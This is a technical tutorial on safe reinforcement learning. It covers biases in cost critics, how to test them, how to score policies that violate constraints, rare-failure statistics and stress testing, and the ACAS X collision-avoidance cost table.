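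A network also tends to smooth over sharp boundaries. The diving aircraft from the first section crashes from any height below 149 metres and can pull out from any height above it. Suppose the network's predicted crash risk instead falls steadily from 100% at 139 metres to 0% at 159 metres. At 145 metres it predicts a 70% risk, although a crash is certain, and at 153 metres it predicts 30%, although the aircraft can escape. These errors cancel on average, but they show up when the network predicts a middling risk for a state and every run from that state ends the same way.

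Another error arises because the algorithm chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.10, and the critic's error on each is independently +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.05 three times out of four and 0.15 otherwise, so it averages 0.075, which is 25% below the true cost. The Bellman update passes this underestimate back to earlier states.

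*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimates of SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 episodes and found that the cost critics in CPO and PID-Lagrangian also consistently underestimated costs.

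With a safety value, the algorithm selects the action with the largest predicted margin, so the same overestimation bias enlarges the region that the critic classifies as safe. If that region keeps growing during training but violations that start inside it do not fall, this bias is a likely cause.

Even a small error in the estimated cost can make a Lagrangian method adjust its multiplier in the wrong direction. A reward critic that overestimates every action by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly, but a Lagrangian method compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.010, the true cost is 0.012 and the estimate is 0.009, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

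Large penalties cause a different problem when one critic learns reward and penalty together. With a stall penalty of 10,000, values in the climbing example range from about −10,000 to 100. A network accurate to 1% of that range can be wrong by 101, which is more than the value of the cautious climb. With a penalty of 200, the same relative accuracy gives an error of 3. The problem shows up as wrong predicted returns even in states far from any failure. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid it.

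Hidden state can make a critic wrong for every individual flight but right on average. Suppose 5% of aircraft carry ice that the sensors do not detect, and the chance of a stall is 40% with ice and 0.2% without. For identical sensor readings, the best possible critic predicts 2.2% in both cases. The predicted and observed stall rates match overall, and the error appears only when the designer groups the simulated runs by whether the aircraft carried ice.

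Finally, a critic that is accurate in simulation can still be wrong about the real aircraft. The humanoid safety critic of Chen and colleagues misclassified as safe 0.21% of the states that led to a loss of balance in simulation, and 20.3% of such states on the real robot. The error rate of a network fitted directly to the recorded outcomes also rose, from 0.09% to 19.9%, so a better learning rule would probably not have prevented this increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor signals on the real robot were one cause.

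### Comparing predicted cost with observed cost

A designer can test a cost critic in five steps:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, with any safety filter set as it was when the critic learned its values.
2. Sample start states from normal flights, and a separate set near the predicted safety boundary.
3. Record the critic's prediction for each start state.
4. Fly many simulated runs from each state, with new random gusts every time.
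5. Group the states by predicted value and compare the average prediction in each group with the average observed cost.

The observed cost must use the same discounting as the critic. With a discounted failure value, a run that stalls at step t has a value of γᵗ, and a run without a stall has a value of zero, so a correct prediction can be far below the share of runs that stall.

The table shows an invented result for 1,000 start states from normal flights, with 100 runs from each.

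| Predicted failure value | Start states | Average predicted | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 600 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 250 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Above 0.5 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In the group of states the critic rates safest, which a filter would let through, the observed cost is more than five times the prediction. The averages over all states, 0.076 predicted and 0.088 observed, make the critic seem only slightly optimistic.

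The designer should then look at individual states in that group. An average of 0.011 could mean that all 600 states carry a risk of about 1%. It could also mean that 594 states carry a risk of about 0.1% and the aircraft stalls almost immediately from the other six. In the second case the critic has missed a small unsafe region, and the designer can add flights that start there to the training data. Because the risk can be concentrated in a few states, the statistical uncertainty depends on the number of start states as well as the number of runs.

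The number of episodes limits which failures the test can detect. The 100 episodes that Wu and colleagues used are enough when most episodes incur some cost. But if a failure occurs once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that 100 episodes will contain none. Much rarer failures need special sampling methods.

For a safety value, the designer compares the predicted margin with the smallest margin in each run and counts how often the signs disagree. Overall accuracy can mislead. If 20 of 1,000 states lead to a violation, a critic that classifies every state as safe is 98% accurate. Chen and colleagues instead consider only the states that lead to a violation and report the share that the critic classifies as safe. This share was 49% in their simplest simulated task for a critic trained with the one-step discounted equation. That critic also gave only 22% of the longest possible warning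 time.

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) tests its critic on 1,000 combinations of start and goal near the predicted boundary, because mistakes are most likely there. The critic predicted the outcome correctly in about 95% of cases in a navigation task, but in only 75% when a robot arm had to grasp and lift an object.

### Comparing with an exact grid solution

A crash in a simulated run does not prove that the start state was outside the viability kernel, because the run tests only one policy and another might have saved the aircraft. If the system has few enough state variables, the designer can use an exact grid solution to determine whether the state was outside the kernel. The designer can train a critic on a simplified aircraft, for example one in level flight described only by position and heading, and compare the sign of the critic's value with that of the exact value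 in every grid cell. Comparing the critic with the undiscounted solution also reveals any error that discounting causes.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used an exact solution to choose 250 start states from which a simulated vehicle could avoid failure. A learned policy with access to the full state stayed safe from 246 of them, and one with only camera images stayed safe from 240.

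Jang and Xiao (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. They trained networks to predict safety values for a Dubins car among different arrangements of obstacles. They then measured how much of the true safe set each network identified and whether it produced any "false-safe" states, which it classified as safe although no policy could avoid a collision.

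Three of six existing methods identified at least 98% of the safe set in each of nine settings, but in every scene they also classified some unsafe states as safe (false-safe states). When the car started from states that these networks classified as safe and followed their policies, it collided in up to 14.6% of runs. Another method had no false-safe states in seven settings but identified only 69% to 95% of the safe set there.

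One of their tests used the lowest of the exact safety values for each obstacle alone as the value for the whole scene. This still produced false-safe states in every scene type with several obstacles, because the car could avoid each obstacle separately but not all of them with one manoeuvre. The result is relevant to aircraft with several limits. For example, if an aircraft could climb away from terrain or descend away from traffic, but not do both, two accurate critics, one for each danger, would both predict safety.

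Jang and Xiao also identify a bias in training a network to satisfy the safety equation. The true value has creases, for example where turning left and turning right are equally good. They prove that, without disturbances, a function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at creases and still be too high, but never too low. Their own method therefore requires two inequalities instead:

- The predicted value never exceeds the current margin.
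- Under the best action, the predicted value never falls.

If the predicted margin is 3 metres and both conditions hold, the predicted and real margins both stay at 3 metres or more throughout the flight. Training raises the prediction as far as the conditions allow and repeatedly searches for states that break the second condition.

The resulting network had no false-safe states (within the grid's accuracy) and no collisions in the nine settings, and it identified 97% to nearly 100% of the safe set. However, it failed in some scenes with more than six obstacles nearby. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid, collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% when using a network trained separately for each scene. The new method missed the largest share of safe states among dense obstacles, where it identified only 79%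 of a reference safe set. The second condition is a training target, so the network has no formal guarantee.

### Critics that overestimate risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the cost critic cautious by adding a term to the training loss. The term raises the predicted failure probability of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore rates unfamiliar actions as dangerous until there is data to the contrary. Before each step, the program samples up to 100 actions from the policy until it finds one with predicted risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

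This method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods in simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, and earned similar or better task rewards. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first. Stricter limits also slowed learning.

An ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. Wu and colleagues use the critics' average prediction plus k standard deviations as the cost estimate. Suppose five critics predict 0.006, 0.008, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.016. The average is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.0034, so with k = 2 the estimate is 0.017. The average is below a limit of 0.012, but the estimate exceeds it, so the algorithm makes the policy more cautious.

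A larger k generally reduced violations in the experiments, but too large a k limited the reward. On two robot tasks, the algorithm never found a policy within the limit when k = 0. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the same remedy to learning from recorded data, with the drawback that it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

Ensembles are less useful when failures are rare. In a button-pressing task with infrequent costs, Wu and colleagues' cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. Critics that have seen no failures can all predict a cost near zero, which makes their standard deviation small.

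Gao and colleagues' method stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost only to states that resemble them. It then adjusts the size of this cost by comparing the critic's predictions with costs from sampled flights. In their tests, the bias in these predictions shrank towards zero, and violations fell without a general loss of reward. When they replaced the extra cost with a fixed constant, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every prediction is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the critic where it is wrong.

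### Learning the tail of the cost

An ordinary cost critic predicts only the average cost. If one policy incurs a cost of 10 on every flight and another incurs 100 on a tenth of flights and 0 on the rest, both average 10. A distributional critic learns the distribution of costs, usually as a set of quantiles (the levels that given fractions of flights stay below). The algorithm can then limit the average cost of the worst tenth of flights, called the conditional value at risk, which is 10 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

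Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, pools the quantiles from several critics and, in some tasks, discards the lowest cost quantiles to counter underestimation. In navigation, its bias converged to zero during training, while the other methods tested were either too cautious or unstable. Li and colleagues also trained policies for simulated cars and tested each in 2,000 runs per scenario. In the table, CAL is the ensemble method of Wu and colleagues, and ORAC uses the same distributional critics as COX-Q but explores differently.

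| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions; timeouts | 194; 2 | 186; 1 | 97; 887 | 99; 0 |
| Intersection: collisions; timeouts | 33; 0 | 23; 1 | 18; 12 | 12; 0 |
| T-junction: collisions; timeouts | 55; 0 | 36; 17 | 28; 86 | 21; 5 |

Both distributional methods had fewer collisions than the others, but ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking runs in time. COX-Q did not have this problem, although it still collided in 5% of its overtaking runs. Li and colleagues attribute these collisions to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without warning. They trained each policy only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

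Quantiles can also miss rare failures. With 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the 98th percentile across flights. If the safety signal is 1 for a flight that stalls and 0 otherwise, and 1% of flights stall, all 25 quantiles are correctly zero, and so is any average of them. An ordinary critic, which estimates the mean, could still learn the value of 0.01.

### Bounds on the network's output

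None of these remedies proves that a particular critic is right. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on how far a network departs from the safety equation anywhere in a chosen region, which in turn bounds the error in the value. If the predicted margin is always within 2 metres of the true one, every state with a prediction above 2 metres is safe, every state below −2 metres is unsafe, and the designer treats those in between as unsafe. A wider bound therefore excludes more of the usable flight envelope.

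The bound applies to the equations of motion in the model, so it does not cover differences between the model and the aircraft. Exact checks of neural networks can also be slow. The general problem is NP-complete (Marchesini et al.), so no known method solves every case quickly.

Sampling can support a statistical bound instead. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses sampled errors to move the cut-off between safe and unsafe values. For one well-trained network on the Dubins car, the original cut-off was too cautious, and moving it enlarged the safe set. Among a million states sampled from the enlarged set, about 32 led to a violation. Designers can also compare networks by the size of this correction when no grid solution exists. But the violation rate is a fraction of sampled states, so a policy that often visits those few violating states would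 fail far more often than that rate.

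## Scoring and comparing policies that violate constraints

Simulated runs test the critic and also give a return and a cost for each finished policy. The choice is easy if one policy has both the highest return and the lowest cost. Often, though, the policy with the highest return exceeds the cost limit, and the designer needs a rule for how much the violation counts against that policy.

### Three policies and six scores

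Suppose that each unsafe step adds 1 to a run's cost and that the mean cost per run must not exceed 25. Policy X has a return of 18 and a cost of 10 in every run. Policy Z has a return of 30 and a cost of 40 in every run. Policy Y has a return of 24 and a mean cost of 24, but 19 out of 20 runs have a cost of about 9.5 and the other has a cost of 300.

| Score | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
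| Return alone | 18 | 24 | 30 | Z |
| Return minus cost | 8 | 0 | −10 | X |
| Return minus 0.2 × cost | 16 | 19.2 | 22 | Z |
| Return, or zero if over the limit | 18 | 24 | 0 | Y |
| Return, or minus infinity if over the limit | 18 | 24 | −∞ | Y |
| Feasibility first, then return | second | first | third | Y |

Unaltered return accurately measures task performance and is the figure to compare with the reward critic's predictions. It should be reported with the constraint cost, because a policy can earn its return by violating constraints. In one of the simulated robot tasks in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the robot earns reward for circling at a set radius, and an ordinary PPO policy circled outside the permitted area for the whole episode.

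Return minus weighted cost treats every unit of cost as worth the same amount of return, whether the policy is above or below the limit. That suits costs such as fuel. For safety, the designer seldom knows the right weight, and a small change in it can alter which policy ranks first. Z ranks first at any weight below 0.375, Y between 0.375 and 0.429, and X above that. The ranking also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes return minus cost 170 for X, 216 for Y and 260 for Z, so Z replaces X in first place. The Lagrange multiplier from training is no better as a weight, because each training run ends with a different multiplier.

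Giving violating policies a score of zero works only if compliant policies have positive returns. In a tracking task where the reward is minus the error, every return is negative, so a score of zero would rank violating policies first. A score of minus infinity avoids this but makes averages useless, since one violating policy among ten makes the mean minus infinity. It also gives a policy with a mean cost of 25.35 the same score as one with a mean cost of 275. Neither score is suitable as a training reward. If the reward for a violation were minus infinity, every state with any chance of a violation would have a value of minus infinity, so the critic's values would be the same for small and large risks.

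Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. This feasibility-first rule needs no weight for trading safety against reward, and rescaling the rewards does not change the ranking. They argue that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain. The ranking is therefore useful only if the limit is well chosen. In the example, the rule treats Y's mean cost of 24 as no worse than X's 10, so it ranks Y higher for its greater return.

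The simplest tie-break is to compare returns. Ray and colleagues use a stricter one for policies with equal amounts of training. One policy beats another only if it is at least as good on both return and average cost during training, and better on at least one. If Y had the higher cost during training, neither X nor Y would beat the other, and the designer would have to decide which difference matters more.

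Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits where any violation is catastrophic. They argue that a limit such as 25 explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour and turns the problem statement into a setting to tune. X, Y and Z all fail with a limit of zero, which is right if each unit of cost is a collision. But where gusts make some risk unavoidable, every policy fails, so a limit of zero can't be used to rank them.

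### A tail measure exposes Y

The next table also lists two counts of violating runs and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs.

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| Runs above the limit of 25 | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Runs above four times the limit | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 10 | 300 | 40 |

Y now looks by far the worst. If a cost of 300 means a long stall, few operators would accept that on one flight in 20, and X is the only reasonable choice. A CVaR limit of 25 would allow only X. A limit of 50 would also allow Z, which exceeds the original limit on every run, so the designer should keep the limit on the mean as well.

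CVaR depends on the fraction of runs included in the tail. Y's CVaR is 300 for the worst 5%, 155 for the worst 10% and 82 for the worst 20%. Over all runs it equals the mean, 24. A failure much rarer than the chosen fraction barely affects CVaR. If Y's worst run happened once in 10,000 flights, its CVaR for the worst 5% would be about 10.1, almost the same as X's.

A short test may miss the tail. In 20 runs, Y has a 36% chance of producing no expensive run, in which case its measured mean cost is 9.5, slightly better than X's. It has a 38% chance of producing exactly one, which gives the true mean of 24. With two or more, the measured mean is at least 38.5, well over the limit. The same policy can therefore look very safe, barely safe or clearly unsafe. Even with 128 runs, Y would appear to break the limit 46% of the time. Leaving out the violating runs as outliers would make the estimate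 worse, because the remaining runs always average 9.5.

### Current benchmark practice

For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues record the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. To compare algorithms across tasks, they average only the cost above the limit, as a fraction of ordinary PPO's excess:

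max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d)

where J_C is the average cost per episode and d is the limit. Because the numerator is never negative, very safe behaviour on one task cannot offset violations on another.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports normalised reward alongside cost as a fraction of the limit, marks the policies that exceed the limit, and highlights the best reward among those that comply. Benchmarks for learning from recorded data use a similar rule. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol, in which a policy counts as safe if its average cost does not exceed the limit. It uses three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and notes that average cost does not show whether the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

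Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25, ten random seeds and 128 test episodes. An algorithm wins a setting if it has the highest reward among those within the limit. These are the results for five of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Wins out of 24 | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (a relative of CPO) | 6 | 83% |
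| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% |

P3O has the most wins, but it broke the limit in seven of the 24 settings. A designer who must choose an algorithm before seeing the results might prefer PPO-Lagrangian, which broke it in only one. PPO's two wins show that in some settings an algorithm can ignore the limit and still stay within it, so success in those settings is little evidence of safe learning.

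Rankings like these also depend on tuning. On a box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1. This setting limits the size of each policy update and has nothing to do with safety, but the rewards of P3O and both Lagrangian methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

### What to report

The designer should first report the final policy's mean cost, along with the limit and the number of test runs. This cost has to be measured in the real environment or the full simulator because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a policy that meets the limit in a learned model of the environment may still exceed it in the real one.

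A second figure should cover violations throughout training. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training, because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. If the rate times the episode length is within the limit, the average training episode complied. They acknowledge that the rate can hide large swings in cost, and that a much longer run can average away early failures. For example, if training has a cost rate of 0.1 for the first million steps and 0.01 for the next nine million, the overall rate is 0.019, or 19 per episode of 1,000 steps. This is within a limit of 25 even though the early episodes cost 100 each. If training continues to 100 million steps at the lower rate, the overall rate falls to 0.011 while the total cost rises from 190,000 to 1,090,000. When training takes place on real aircraft, the total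 matters more, because the damage from each violation has to be repaired.

Reporting how often a policy violates a constraint, and how severely, helps explain its mean cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports the share of episodes above the limit and the share above four times the limit, which it calls the catastrophe rate. On a car-driving task, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 36.1. It exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes, and in most of those episodes (13.2% of the total) it exceeded four times the limit. The paper's new method had a catastrophe rate of 12.7%, but it did better than PPO-Lagrangian in only four of six paired comparisons, so the paper calls the direction of the difference inconsistent.

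Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) give one of the fullest reports in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling, so perfect tracking would have broken the limit. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. Their method, PS2-RL, uses a safety filter that relies on a learned backup policy.

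| Method | Position error | Safe episodes, all seeds | Safe episodes, middle half of seeds | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 45.5% | 0.62 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 64.3% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 m |
| PS2-RL | 0.59 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

The size of a policy's largest violation distinguishes policies that a pass/fail score would treat alike. SAC with a high penalty broke the limit by at most 4 millimetres, while CPO went 2.41 metres above the ceiling.

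The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the seeds, makes CPO look better than it was. Researchers use this average because a few unusual runs cannot distort it, but for safety those runs are often the ones that matter. Discarding the worst quarter of the seeds raises CPO's figure from 70.0% to 83.3%. The 95% confidence interval, from 33.3% to 100%, better shows how unpredictable its training was.

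Results from only a few seeds can also be misleading. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds on the easiest version of every task. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

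A method's average cost can be within the limit even when one of its policies exceeds it. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method had an average cost of 0.68 over three seeds on a drone task with a cost limit of 1, and it counted as safe. But the spread was 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures suggest that two policies had almost no cost and the third had about twice the permitted amount. With six seeds, the average was 0.74 and the spread was 0.67. An engineer installs only one policy, so each candidate needs its own test.

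### How many clean runs prove that failures are rare

Suppose that a policy completes n independent runs without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn equals about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore

p ≤ 3/n

By the rule of three, a hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is probably below 3%. Each of the PS2-RL policies completed 1,000 episodes without a failure, which lowers the bound to 0.3%. Yun and colleagues make a stronger claim for their method, based on a proof that assumes known dynamics.

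To support a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, a designer would need about three billion hours without a failure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so the fleet would need about 40 years to fly that many hours. One failure in n hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 4.7/n, so the test would have to run for 4.7 billion hours.

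Simulation is faster. The fastest CRAX tasks run at about a million steps per second on one graphics processor. A flight simulator that matched this speed, with 50 control steps per second of flight, would simulate three billion flight hours in about 17 years, or in one year on 17 processors. But a result with no violations would apply only to the simulated aircraft and weather.

The runs must also be independent and representative of the conditions in service. A million flights from the same ten starting conditions, with little variation in the gusts, provide far less evidence than the formula implies. Strictly, the count restarts from zero whenever the designer changes the policy.

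### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then correcting for the difference. The designer weights each run by

w = probability of the run in reality / probability of the run in the test

and averages the weights of the failed runs, counting all other runs as zero.

For example, suppose a policy always stalls in a certain gust, which occurs on one flight in a million, and never stalls otherwise. The designer changes the simulator so that the gust occurs on one flight in ten. In 10,000 runs, about 1,000 stall, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The estimated stall probability is 1,000 × 0.00001/10,000, which equals the true value of one in a million, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to be equally precise.

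The method can be badly wrong if the policy has another way to fail. Suppose the aircraft also stalls after a certain sideslip, which occurs on one flight in 100,000 in reality but only one in 10 million in the modified simulator. The true stall probability is now 11 in a million. The sideslip has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, so the designer will almost certainly still get an estimate of one in a million with a standard error of 3%. If the sideslip does appear once, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1%. These rare, very high estimates make the average over many repetitions of the test correct, even though almost every test gives a stall probability 11 times too low.

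Katz and colleagues say that choosing the test conditions is the difficult part. The cross-entropy method adjusts these conditions in rounds. In each round, the designer simulates a batch of runs, selects those that came closest to failure and shifts the test conditions towards them. This helps find a region of failures, but it can concentrate the test on the first region it finds and miss others.

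### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning against the system under test. The learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft, and earns reward for causing a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of the ACAS X collision avoidance logic. In their reward function:

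- A near mid-air collision (NMAC) earns a large bonus.
- A run that ends without one incurs a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
- Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of what happened.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the most likely one has the highest return. Without the third term, the search could produce implausible failures, such as a pilot suddenly diving into the other aircraft.

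The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. They chose starting positions that were likely to lead to an NMAC and then searched for the worst outcome, so 18% is not the system's failure rate. Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told a pilot to climb, but before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the instruction to reverse came too late. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who first moved in the opposite direction to the instruction.

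In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 NMACs, some of which revealed a coordination problem. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In those NMACs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, as were the developers of TCAS, the older system that ACAS X is designed to replace.

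Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed on 28 paths, from 10 starting positions. When they reversed the search, TCAS alone failed on 39 paths, from 22 starting positions. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The counts favour ACAS X, but they do not measure how much safer it is, because they count a very unlikely path the same as a more likely one.

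Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total risk can still be much larger. If the most likely failure path has a probability of one in a billion, a million different paths of similar probability would add up to about one in a thousand. The bound may not hold if the search settles on a less likely path, which Koren and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

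Lee and colleagues say that when a search finds no failure, one may still exist. A failure it finds is real only if the simulator is accurate. Their simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, and it left out the early traffic warnings that would make some sudden manoeuvres less likely.

Katz and colleagues conclude that probability estimates and stress tests do not guarantee performance, because they do not cover every possible scenario. Formal methods can give guarantees by considering every outcome possible under stated assumptions. They become difficult to apply as systems grow, so engineers often have to use them on a simplified model or one part of the system.

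## Collision avoidance by cost table in ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), an internationally standardised system that warns pilots of other aircraft, acts directly on a stored value function. Every second it looks up the expected cost of each instruction it could give the pilot and gives the one with the lowest cost. Engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer calculated the values from it by dynamic programming rather than trial and error. Dynamic programming applies the Bellman equation backwards from the end of an encounter. The calculation weights every outcome by its probability in the model, so unlike a learned critic it does not need rare failures in training data.

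ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have to carry. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and picks the gentlest instruction that provides enough separation. Engineers added many rules to handle noisy sensors and changing situations. Katz and colleagues report that any change to these rules can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

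*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) proposed computing the instructions instead. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos extended the method into a fuller prototype at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They published its costs, so readers can see how the values arise, although engineers later retuned the system.

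### States, advisories and the backward calculation

The simplest version of the prototype covers a head-on encounter with one intruder, which has no collision avoidance system. Neither aircraft turns, and the sensors are perfect. Five variables describe the state:

| Variable | Grid | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, every 100 | 21 |
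| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, every 250 | 21 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | The same | 21 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 seconds, every second | 41 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | Already discrete | 23 |

Multiplying these gives 8.7 million states. The time to closest approach replaces both the horizontal distance and the closing speed, which keeps the table small.

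The actions are called resolution advisories. The first can be an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction or withdraw it. In the model, the pilot starts the first manoeuvre after exactly 5 seconds and any later one after 3 seconds. At other times both aircraft accelerate up or down at random.

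Each event has a cost:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision (NMAC) | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward for ending an advisory once the danger has passed. In this simple model, an NMAC occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically at closest approach.

The calculation starts at closest approach, where the cost of every state is known, and works back one second at a time:

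J_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds to go, C is the immediate cost of advisory a, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The equation has no discount factor, so an NMAC 40 seconds away counts as much as an immediate one, and the NMAC part of the expected cost equals the probability of an NMAC.

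In an invented encounter with three altitude bands, the aircraft collide if ours ends in the middle one. A collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.01; the example omits the pilot's delay and the small reward. With one step to go, an aircraft in the middle band stays there with probability 0.6 if it receives no advisory and 0.1 if the system tells it to climb. The expected cost is 0.6 without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 with one, so the best action is to climb and the value is 0.11. An aircraft in either outer band drifts back to the middle with probability 0.2 without an advisory and never does with one, so the best action is to issue an advisory and the value is 0.01.

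With two steps to go, waiting in the middle band costs 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.07, assuming the system acts correctly one step later. Climbing at once costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, because continuing an advisory adds no further cost. The state therefore has to include the current advisory.

For the prototype, the calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a table of 263 megabytes. Between grid points, the system interpolates the cost of each advisory and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. It cannot interpolate the advisories, since there is no useful average of "climb" and "descend".

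### When an alert is worth its cost

The advisories depend only on the ratios between costs, and here one NMAC is as bad as 100 alerts. If the choice were between alerting now and never alerting, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. But the system can also wait a second and decide again, so it compares the cost of alerting now with the cost of waiting and then choosing the best action.

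Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos show this in an encounter with an intruder climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. After 15 seconds, the expected costs are 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system issues a descend advisory. The intruder later levels off, and the system strengthens the advisory. The aircraft pass 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS issues a climb advisory after 4 seconds and reverses it 10 seconds later. The aircraft pass 94 feet apart, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

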